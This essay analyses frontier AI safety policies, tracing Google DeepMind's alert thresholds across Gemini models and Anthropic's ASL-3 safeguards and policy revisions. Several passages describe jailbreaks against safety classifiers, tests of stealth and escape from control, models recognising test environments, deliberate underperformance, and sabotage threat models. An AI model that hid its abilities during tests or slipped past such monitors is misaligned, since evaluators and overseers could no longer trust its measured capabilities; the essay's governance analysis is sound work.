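The case for Google's alert thresholds depends mostly on how long safeguards take to build. If they took an afternoon, a developer would need no lead time and so no alert, but it would still have to decide what to do with a finished model whose test results were ambiguous. The case for acting when a capability cannot be ruled out, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, depends more on the limits of testing. A company could therefore drop one practice and still have good reasons to keep the other.

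### The precautionary principle

The argument belongs to a family of views called the precautionary principle, which developed in environmental policy. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak version of the principle because it rejects uncertainty as a reason for delay but doesn't require anyone to act.

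The strong version of the precautionary principle requires protective action whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted the weak version as sensible but argued that the strong one forbids every option, including doing nothing, because precautions carry risks of their own. A regulator that demands years of trials for a new drug protects patients from its side effects but also leaves them without a treatment that might have saved them. Sunstein argued that people think the strong version gives guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

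The objection applies to AI. A developer that withholds a model because it might help a terrorist also withholds it from people working on vaccines, so the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out both releasing the model and withholding it.

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the paralysis comes from leaving the principle vague. A usable version must specify how good the evidence has to be, how bad the harm has to be and what precaution follows. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportional. The version of the principle that recommends it must not also count against it (consistency), and among the precautions that pass this test, the less costly should be preferred (efficiency).

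Suppose the rule is to act when there is a credible path to mass casualties. A narrow filter on questions about pathogens passes the consistency test, because there is no comparably credible way for the filter itself to cause them. A ban on all biology questions might fail the test if it seriously held back work against pandemics. The filter would also be more efficient than withholding the model if it protected people about as well.

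Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only under certain conditions: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The worst cases must also be realistic. An AI developer deciding on a release may well lack reliable probabilities. But the developer and its users care a great deal about the gains, so Gardiner's principle fits the decision badly unless the safeguards preserve most of them. This is another reason the argument for acting early requires safeguards that impose little burden.

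The strong version of the precautionary principle would make alert thresholds pointless. If any conceivable path to a weapon were enough to require action, nobody would need a test score to decide when to begin. The weak version isn't enough by itself, because a company could agree that uncertainty is no excuse and still never act. Alert thresholds need the weak version together with a stated level of evidence and a response in proportion to the risk. Google DeepMind's framework includes the last of these, as it calls for safeguards "proportionate with expected impact". The company doesn't publish its thresholds, so outsiders have to trust that it has set the level of evidence sensibly.

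### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. They can act early, perhaps wastefully, or leave society exposed while they wait. The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, attributes this evidence dilemma to the fact that AI systems change faster than good evidence about their risks arrives. The report also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because more models can now distinguish tests from real use. If so, the dilemma is getting worse, because the evidence governments are waiting for is becoming harder to collect.

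The dilemma is milder for a developer in one respect, because a company can loosen a bad filter in its next update, while a legislature may need years to repeal a bad law. Acting early on poor evidence is therefore less risky for the company, at least for safeguards that are as easy to reverse.

An alert threshold eases the dilemma by letting a developer decide, before it has a finished model and a release date to defend, what evidence should prompt it to act. It does not remove the dilemma, because choosing a good threshold requires knowing how test scores relate to real danger, and that evidence is missing.

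### Waiting for demonstrated harm

Some people think that the burden of proof should lie with those who want safeguards. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, set out a general form of this view in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. His main argument is that if policy is built around worst cases, many of the best cases never happen, and nobody can count the inventions that were lost.

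Thierer's argument is strongest against laws that require permission in advance. Alert thresholds are rules that a company applies to its own products, so they restrict inventors much less. Thierer also makes an exception for compelling cases of serious harm. Much of the disagreement is over whether a high score on a biology test is such a case, and it probably isn't when even the testers regard the score as indirect evidence.

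Other critics focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that anyone who warns of misuse should compare the model with existing tools, such as web search, and account for existing defenses. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and found too little evidence to assess the marginal risk of open models. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *AI as Normal Technology* that safeguards inside a model are often in the wrong place. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put more effort into downstream defenses, such as email filters.

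It is fair to ask for a comparison with a baseline, and the frameworks partly do this, because uplift is by definition a gain over a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues showed that the evidence was thin, but they did not show that the risk was small. People still disagree about what to do when nobody knows how large the gain is.

Marginal risk also depends on what other companies do. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to take this into account, on the reasoning that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable ones are already public with few safeguards. That may well be true of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

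The case for waiting until harm is demonstrated depends on how the harm is likely to begin. In cybersecurity, a new kind of attack often does limited damage at first, and defenders can learn from it. But the first failure can also be large and fast. Barrett and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software in 2012, sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. With biological weapons, the first clear evidence that a model can help a novice might be an outbreak.

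## Google's alerts in practice, from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google's Gemini models began to reach alert thresholds in 2025, first for cyberattacks and then for CBRN weapons. For more than a year, Google concluded each time that the model had not reached the CCL, although in one case it took months to decide. In October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the biological or the cyber CCL.

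| Model | CBRN | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring 2025) | CCL not reached | First alert; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | First alert; CCL undecided, later judged not reached | Alert; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Below a redefined alert threshold | Alert; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Below the alert threshold | Alert; CCL not reached |
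| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) and 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | CCL judged unlikely, from 3.1 Pro's results | Extra tests; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Alert; CCL ruled out "with reasonable confidence" | Alert; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Biological CCL not ruled out | CCL not ruled out |

### The first cyber alert

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit, a claim Google called "inaccurate". Google then published a six-page model card, which an AI governance expert faulted for "meager" information about safety testing, Fortune reported. In early May, the detailed technical report was still to come, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

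This was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. To design its cyber tests, Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what resources each step had required and how far AI might reduce them. It then chose four skills to test: reconnaissance, writing attack tools, using them, and staying hidden. The tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data.

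The best Gemini 2.5 result was 6 of the 12 hardest exercises. Google responded to the alert by adding safeguards and testing more often.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that works on several lines of reasoning at once, solved only 4 of the 12, but Google counted it as past the alert threshold too. The threshold may have been 4 or lower, or Google may also have considered the easier exercises and its experts' opinions. Outsiders cannot tell because Google did not publish the threshold.

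### Deep Think and the CBRN alert

Google gave Deep Think a separate, full round of tests because it was much stronger than earlier Gemini 2.5 models. Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced detailed technical knowledge about biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but that no Gemini model "consistently or completely", in wording quoted by the AI Agent Index, enabled a user to get through the hardest stages of making a weapon.

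The tests of Deep Think began with multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, where it beat the previous best Gemini model on every benchmark shown. Experts then judged its answers to open-ended questions, which ranged from beginner questions to problems that would normally require a PhD and years of experience. They also tried to get dangerous help from it. Some answers were more precise than before and might have worked in practice. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model gave uplift "in some stages of some harm journeys", meaning the steps from an idea to an attack.

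Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and that it would take further study to determine whether the model had also reached the CCL. It released the model anyway, on 1 August 2025, with extra safeguards: measures to stop dangerous answers, several layers of monitoring for misuse, and limits or bans for abusive accounts. Google had testers try to defeat these safeguards, including with jailbreaks, and argued in an internal safety case that the safeguards dealt with the risks it had found.

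This went beyond the written requirements of version 2.0 of the framework, which called for a safety case only when a model had reached a CCL. Nobody had shown that Deep Think had reached one, but Google acted as if it had while it continued to investigate. The alert changed little about security, because Google already protected its model weights at the level it recommended for that CCL.

The safety case was the weak point because Google kept it internal, so outsiders learned its conclusion but could not check the argument. Google also withheld the details of its attack scenarios to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to withhold instructions an attacker could follow, but not obviously a reason to withhold the reasoning about whether a filter works.

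### How Google reversed the finding

In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that Google had been unable in August to rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that later analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met". The report gave this conclusion in one sentence and did not include the analysis.

By then the definition of the CCL had changed. Under the August definition, a model reached the CCL if it significantly assisted "a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 of the framework, published on 22 September, changed the criterion to uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in additional expected harm at severe scale.

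The old definition is about ability, while the new one is about expected harm. Suppose that 20 people a year would attempt an attack and that a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That is a tenfold increase in ability, which sounds substantial. If a successful attack would kill 5,000 people, the additional expected harm is 20 × 0.0009 × 5,000 = 90 deaths a year. If only two people a year would try, it is 9. Expected harm is closer to what a developer should care about, but calculating it requires an estimate of how many people would try, and nobody has a good one. Google calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

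In one respect, the change could make the threshold easier for models to reach. People with medium resources start with more equipment and skill than beginners, so a model that is useless to a beginner might still help them.

Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. The alert disappeared mainly because Google had changed what it was measuring, since the model was no weaker than Deep Think on the published biology tests. It scored higher on one set of laboratory questions and showed no significant change on another, about troubleshooting virology experiments.

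Some evidence suggests that the new measurement was better. For each stage of an attack, testers compared what they could get from Gemini 3 Pro with a baseline answer found on the internet, and most of the benefit they found was saved time. Outside testers similarly found that in chemistry and biology the model saved trained people time, but offered less trained people little and sometimes made things worse for them. Google also looked at early results from a laboratory trial with novices. Other outside testers were slightly less reassuring about radiological and nuclear risks, rating the potential for misuse "moderate" on a scale from minimal to catastrophic, though they also found the answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

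Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place even though the alert no longer applied, and called this a precautionary approach.

### Why 11 out of 12 meant an alert but not a CCL

The alert for cyberattacks remained in place. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard exercises, nearly double the best earlier score. In two of them it found a shortcut the testers had not intended, but Google counted both because the experts thought the model could probably have solved them without it.

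Each of those exercises tests a single difficult task, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. A real attacker has to complete several tasks in sequence, such as finding a way in, exploiting a weakness, mapping the network and breaking into another machine, and failing at any step can end the attempt. A model with an 80% chance of success at each of five steps would complete all five only about a third of the time.

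Google had expected the older exercises to become too easy for models, so it had built 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Its skill at individual parts of an attack was enough to set off the alert, but it apparently couldn't carry out whole attacks well enough to reach the CCL.

The result is only partly reassuring. The cyber CCL concerns uplift to people, and a skilled hacker could join the steps together while the model did the tedious parts. A model that scores zero on tests it takes alone could still be a significant help to such a person. Google treats the exercises as a stand-in for how far a model could cut an attacker's costs, and its experts make the final judgment. Google also called the results on the newer set "preliminary" in the same sentence that said they "confirm" the model was below the CCL.

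A score of zero is also weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when testers make fewer attempts. Google counts an exercise as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and makes between 10 and 200 attempts depending on the model and the difficulty. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would have an 87 percent chance of solving an exercise in 200 attempts, but only about a 10 percent chance in 10.

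### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, but Google judged it still below the CCL. Google also tested the model in Deep Think mode, which uses more computing time on each problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once Google allowed for the cost of the extra computing time.

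Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold for CBRN, but Google described its abilities in stronger terms than its predecessor's. In November, Google had said that Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and "occasionally actionable" information. Three months later, it said that Gemini 3.1 Pro could give "highly accurate and actionable" information, though it still lacked novelty and detail at critical stages. When scores aren't published, such changes in wording are some of the best evidence outsiders have of how fast models are approaching a threshold.

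Google tested the next two models much less. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, in May, it relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, reasoning that the new model had no "meaningful new capabilities" in the areas the framework covers (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026)). It did the same for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July. For both models, it ran additional cyber tests, citing the earlier cyber alert, but reported no additional CBRN tests.

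The alert led Google to keep running cyber tests on models it might otherwise have released based on an older assessment, which is the clearest practical effect of an alert in Google's record. Redefining the CBRN alert may therefore have had a downside even though the safeguards stayed, because Google had no current alert to prompt extra CBRN tests.

Gemini 3.7 Flash then reached the new CBRN alert threshold in August. In tests, experts got only modest uplift on average over what they could find on the web, but some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that Google ruled out the CCL "with reasonable confidence", partly because the model needed an expert to steer it toward some of the details. That reasoning is sensible for novices, who would not know where to steer the model, but less reassuring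 for users with some training, and the new CCL includes people with medium resources.

Google also ruled out the CBRN TCL, which concerns less severe harm than the CCL. A model can therefore be close enough to the CCL to trigger an alert while remaining below the TCL. This seems backward, but Google may have used different scenarios for the two levels, in which case a model could do well on one set and badly on the other.

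The alert could perhaps have come sooner. Gemini 3.7 Flash is based on 3.6 Flash and scored only moderately higher on one set of practical biology tasks (82.1 percent, up from 76.1), so the earlier model may also have been close to the alert threshold. A full round of expert testing in July would have settled the question.

### Areas where no alert sounded

Google also tests its models for harmful manipulation, the ability to speed up AI research, and the stealth and self-knowledge a model would need to escape human control. As of August 2026, it had reported no alerts in any of these areas.

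To test manipulation, Google recruited 610 people through an online platform. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot, while others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in their opinions and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. For both Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, the largest effect was a 3.6-fold increase in the odds of changing someone's belief, which Google placed below the alert threshold.

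The results on AI research are harder to interpret. Google uses a set of research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a solution written by a human expert. Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. None of these results reached the alert threshold. That may well be the right judgment, because tasks that take a person several hours are a small part of research. But readers can't tell what score would set off the alert, since even models that beat the human solution on average did not.

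For Argon, Google went beyond such tests and also looked more broadly at its own research. Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three self-knowledge challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but its results on others were inconsistent. Gemini 3.7 Flash could identify when it was in a test environment but could not bypass the environment's restrictions. Google included evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its CBRN assessment of Argon.

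### Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September for coding, office work and cyber defense. Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCLs for biological weapons and for cyberattacks. In cyber testing, Argon completed all 12 simulated attacks, whereas eleven months earlier Gemini 3 Pro had completed none of 13. The two sets differ in size, so the scores may not be fully comparable, but the choice of exercises is unlikely to explain so large a change.

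The Gemini 3 Pro report had explained that, after such a finding, Google leaves a safety margin for the limits of its tests and scenarios when deciding whether a model has reached a CCL. If the evidence does not exclude the CCL, Google designates the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly. In practice, Google had therefore adopted much the same rule as Anthropic and OpenAI for models above the alert threshold.

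Google wrote safety cases for both areas. It could still argue that Gemini 3 Pro was incapable of causing the harm, but for Argon it had to argue that its safeguards would keep the model under control, so the quality of those safeguards mattered far more.

Such safeguards can fail in two ways, which Google DeepMind assessed separately for Argon. A filter might not recognize a dangerous request at all, which is a failure of coverage. Or it might recognize the request when it is stated plainly but miss it in disguise, which is a failure of robustness against jailbreaks. Google also assessed how severe jailbreaks were, since a jailbreak that reveals one harmless-looking fact is much less serious than one that reveals a whole attack plan. It did this separately for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm.

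Some users do not face the filters, so the main safeguard for them is vetting. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first offered Argon to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide, which shows both what defenders stand to gain and what an attacker could do with a stolen account.

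Gemini 4 Carbon followed four weeks after the Argon announcement. *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) described it as the company's flagship. Four weeks left little time for new laboratory trials or a long outside review. Google can reuse an earlier assessment if a new model brings no relevant gains, as it did with the Flash models, but cybersecurity upgrades could make the earlier results out of date.

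### Whether the alerts bought useful time

The cyberattack alert gave Google a long warning, somewhere between 14 and 18 months. By 1 August 2025, Google had identified Gemini 2.5 Pro, available since late March, as the first model to reach the alert threshold. In October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that a model had reached the CCL.

During that time Google built the harder exercises it needed to distinguish Gemini 3 Pro from Argon. It tested more often, and in July 2026 it strengthened its cyber and CBRN safeguards against jailbreaks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). The same month, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a model that helps defenders find and patch software flaws. Google may have built some of this anyway, for commercial reasons or because attacks were increasing. But a company that had waited for the 12 of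 12 result before starting this work would have been in a much worse position.

The CBRN alerts gave less warning. When Google reported the first, for Deep Think, it already could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, so the alert gave no advance warning. The second, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, came about two months before Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the biological CCL. Anthropic's volunteers spent roughly that long attacking one prototype of its filters. Since Google announced Argon at the end of September, it was probably well into developing the model by August.

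Google assumes that its models will not go from below an alert threshold to a CCL between two rounds of tests. The CBRN results do not strictly contradict this assumption, because Gemini 3.7 Flash set off the alert in between. But they come close to the worst case, in which the alert is set off only at the last test before a model reaches the CCL.

Google was prepared because it already had safeguards, which it had added for Deep Think and kept after later analysis found that Deep Think had been below the CCL. In August 2026 it could update measures that had been running for a year, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* presents the updated versions as a way to block misuse while allowing beneficial uses. The first CBRN alert was probably a false alarm about Deep Think, but it turned out to be the most useful one for Argon. This supports acting early and keeping the safeguards, but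 it is weaker evidence that Google can place an alert at the right distance from the CCL.

### Can a developer define an alarm away?

Google chooses its own thresholds, does not publish them, and can change them. A skeptic could point out that a model set off the CBRN alert in August 2025, and that Google redefined the capability seven weeks later. In November, Google released a model with similar or better scores on the published biology tests, and there was no alert.

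Google replies that the new definition is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". When it introduced the change, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest controls. It could also point out that it kept the CBRN safeguards, so the redefinition did not reduce the work of protecting Gemini 3 Pro.

Both accounts fit the events of 2025, but the events of 2026 count in Google's favor. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the redefined alert threshold, and Google then declined to rule out two CCLs for its most important release of the year. A company that only wanted to avoid alerts would be very unlikely to do that. This shows that models could reach the new threshold, but not whether it was in the right place. The old definition might have produced an alert nine months earlier, for Gemini 3 Pro.

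Google could have answered much of the criticism by assessing Gemini 3 Pro against both the old and new definitions. If the model had crossed the old alert threshold but not the new one, readers would have seen the effect of the change and could have judged the reasons for it. Publishing the threshold scores for cyber exercises or AI research tasks would not help anyone build a weapon, but Google has a strong case for keeping detailed CBRN scenarios secret.

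*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which covers the Gemini 3 Pro report, examines whether a reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. When the reader can't follow a step, even a candid and detailed report can leave them with only "partial traceability" to the decision. The Deep Think reversal fits this description closely, since Google published the tests that raised the doubt in far more detail than the analysis that removed it.

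Disclosure has improved in other ways. A comment on thezvi, a newsletter about AI, credited Google with publishing a model card and safety results at release, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5. But changes to the rules have become less visible. The GovAI researcher who reviewed *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* noted that it was the only version published without a press release.

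## Anthropic's rule: safeguards when a capability cannot be ruled out

Google raises an alert when it sees a positive sign, such as a high test score. Anthropic adopted a different rule in October 2024. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one.

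Anthropic's rule reverses the burden of proof. If testers learned nothing about a model, Google would not have to do anything because there would be no alert, but Anthropic would have to add safeguards because nobody could show that the model was weak enough to go without them. The rule also gives a developer a reason to test well, since only good tests can spare it from having to add the safeguards.

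Anthropic first tried an approach closer to Google's. Its September 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance and repeated every three months, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. Version 2.0 therefore replaced the buffer with "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, but did not define "sufficiently far" numerically. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments to six months or a fourfold rise in effective compute.

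### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first acted on this kind of doubt in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). All earlier Claude models had used the baseline set, ASL-2. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

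The company had decided to prepare ASL-3 protections after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model was far enough below the threshold, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to have to fix its first attempt. Sonnet 3.7 thus served as an alert, although Anthropic did not use that term or define an alert by a score.

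The most direct evidence about Opus 4 came from an uplift trial described in the model's system card (the safety document Anthropic publishes with a release). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent (± 13 points) and the Opus 4 group averaged 63 percent (± 13 points), which Anthropic calculated as a 2.53-fold uplift. Every participant made at least one critical error.

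Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible because the groups were small, and a slightly different average could have changed the result. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the multiple would have been about 2.9, above the 2.8 limit.

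The trial also could not have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous by Anthropic's own standard. The internet group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans from the other group would have given an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic's alternative danger line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach, since it presumably means a gain of 80 percentage points and the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore only reassure Anthropic or leave it in doubt, and a developer that waited for this test to confirm the capability before adding safeguards would never have added them.

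| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more worrying | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Beats experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | A workable design that passes several screens | Not reached | Not reached |

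The other tests gave conflicting results. In two virology tasks, the model worked alone, with tools, on the design and laboratory protocols for acquiring a virus. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one of them. On the knowledge questions, it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. A multiple-choice virology test was no longer useful because even Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the experts. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models for three days and saw substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

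Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, stayed under ASL-2. The two models therefore received different safeguards under the same rule, but Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4 than the rule suggests. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, which called for further evaluation, and Anthropic noted only that it was below the line that would rule the capability in. The uplift trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic may well have been right about Sonnet 4, since experts found it clearly weaker than Opus 4, but Anthropic reached its decision by weighing all the evidence together, as no single test had ruled the capability out.

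Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the decision about Opus 4 in similar terms in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company was not certain that the model posed a severe risk, but could not rule out that it would help a novice terrorist.

### What ASL-3 added

The main deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read each request and answer as they appear and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. To train them, Anthropic wrote out which uses it would prohibit, which were sensitive but permissible and which were plainly harmless, then generated artificial examples of each. (Their running cost and the harmless requests they block are a separate question.)

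Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's defenses on many questions, because making a weapon takes many difficult steps. It offered rewards for finding such jailbreaks, watched criminal forums for them and planned to repair the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. It also gave vetted organizations exemptions for legitimate research.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to model weights has to use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. For example, if the weights filled a terabyte and a thief could send out only one gigabyte an hour unnoticed, the theft would take about six weeks. Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary.

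Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It has kept them, and since 2026 its policy has included a plan to maintain or improve them.

### The insider exclusion

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning certain employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

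Anthropic's definition of a "sophisticated" insider includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Employees without such access count as basic insiders, and ASL-3 still covers them. The change therefore removed the employees best placed to steal the weights from ASL-3's scope.

A reversed burden of proof protects little if the developer can weaken the safeguards it triggers. On the day of the release, the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused Anthropic of retreating from its policy more generally. In March, the company had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

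Anthropic explained the insider change in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The biological danger it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so insiders hardly affected the overall risk.

The comparison with jailbreaks is plausible, but the point about numbers is weaker. One thief who published the weights would give everyone who downloaded them a model without safeguards. Anthropic's own ASL-3 report warns that stolen weights would allow "persistent and unfettered access". A better defense is that no company can easily stop a trusted employee with legitimate access, and that controls such as two-person approval make theft harder even if the standard doesn't require protection against it. Anthropic also published the change before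 it activated ASL-3, so critics could see it. But when a company rewrites a standard a week before having to meet it, people have reason to suspect that it could not meet the old one. The simplest way to address that suspicion would have been to publish an assessment against both versions.

### When judgment replaced tests

The rule proved harder to apply to AI research. From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for this, one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher and a higher one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Crossing the lower threshold would require the company to make a case that its models were unlikely to do serious harm while pursuing their own goals.

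Anthropic practiced making that case before it had to. Although it had determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold, it wrote a pilot report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, and had METR review it (Anthropic, 2025).

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6.

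Read strictly, the rule requires a company to act once it can't confidently rule out a capability. Anthropic instead concluded that its model had not crossed the threshold, but still did the main thing that crossing it would have required. The difference probably had little practical effect in this case. It would matter more at a threshold with expensive safeguards, where a company would have a strong motive to trust its staff's opinion that a model falls short.

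### Version 3 of the policy

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, separates plans that the company expects to achieve regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. (A commitment to pause on its own if safeguards were not ready went in the same rewrite.) The version current in December 2026 is 3.4, which has four thresholds:

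- helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, often called CB-1
- replacing the rare experts needed to create new ones, called CB-2
- being able to carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, such as inside an AI company
- automating or dramatically accelerating research, with AI research as the case Anthropic tests

Anthropic now uses the AI Safety Levels only to describe protections already in place. It found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future capabilities, so it instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make. In 2025, Anthropic justified not applying stronger safeguards to a model by arguing that the model was too weak to be dangerous. Now it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, an argument it can make for a model of any strength.

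Anthropic has not reinstated the sixfold buffer, but it suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards. Such thresholds would resemble Google's alert thresholds.

The new policy also requires risk reports every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and describes their capabilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. However, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask for an outside review at any time.

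Anthropic also has to disclose where its safeguards departed from earlier descriptions. Its August 2026 report revealed that the bioweapon classifiers had not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The added danger may have been slight, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, but the gap began in the month Anthropic activated ASL-3 and lasted eleven months.

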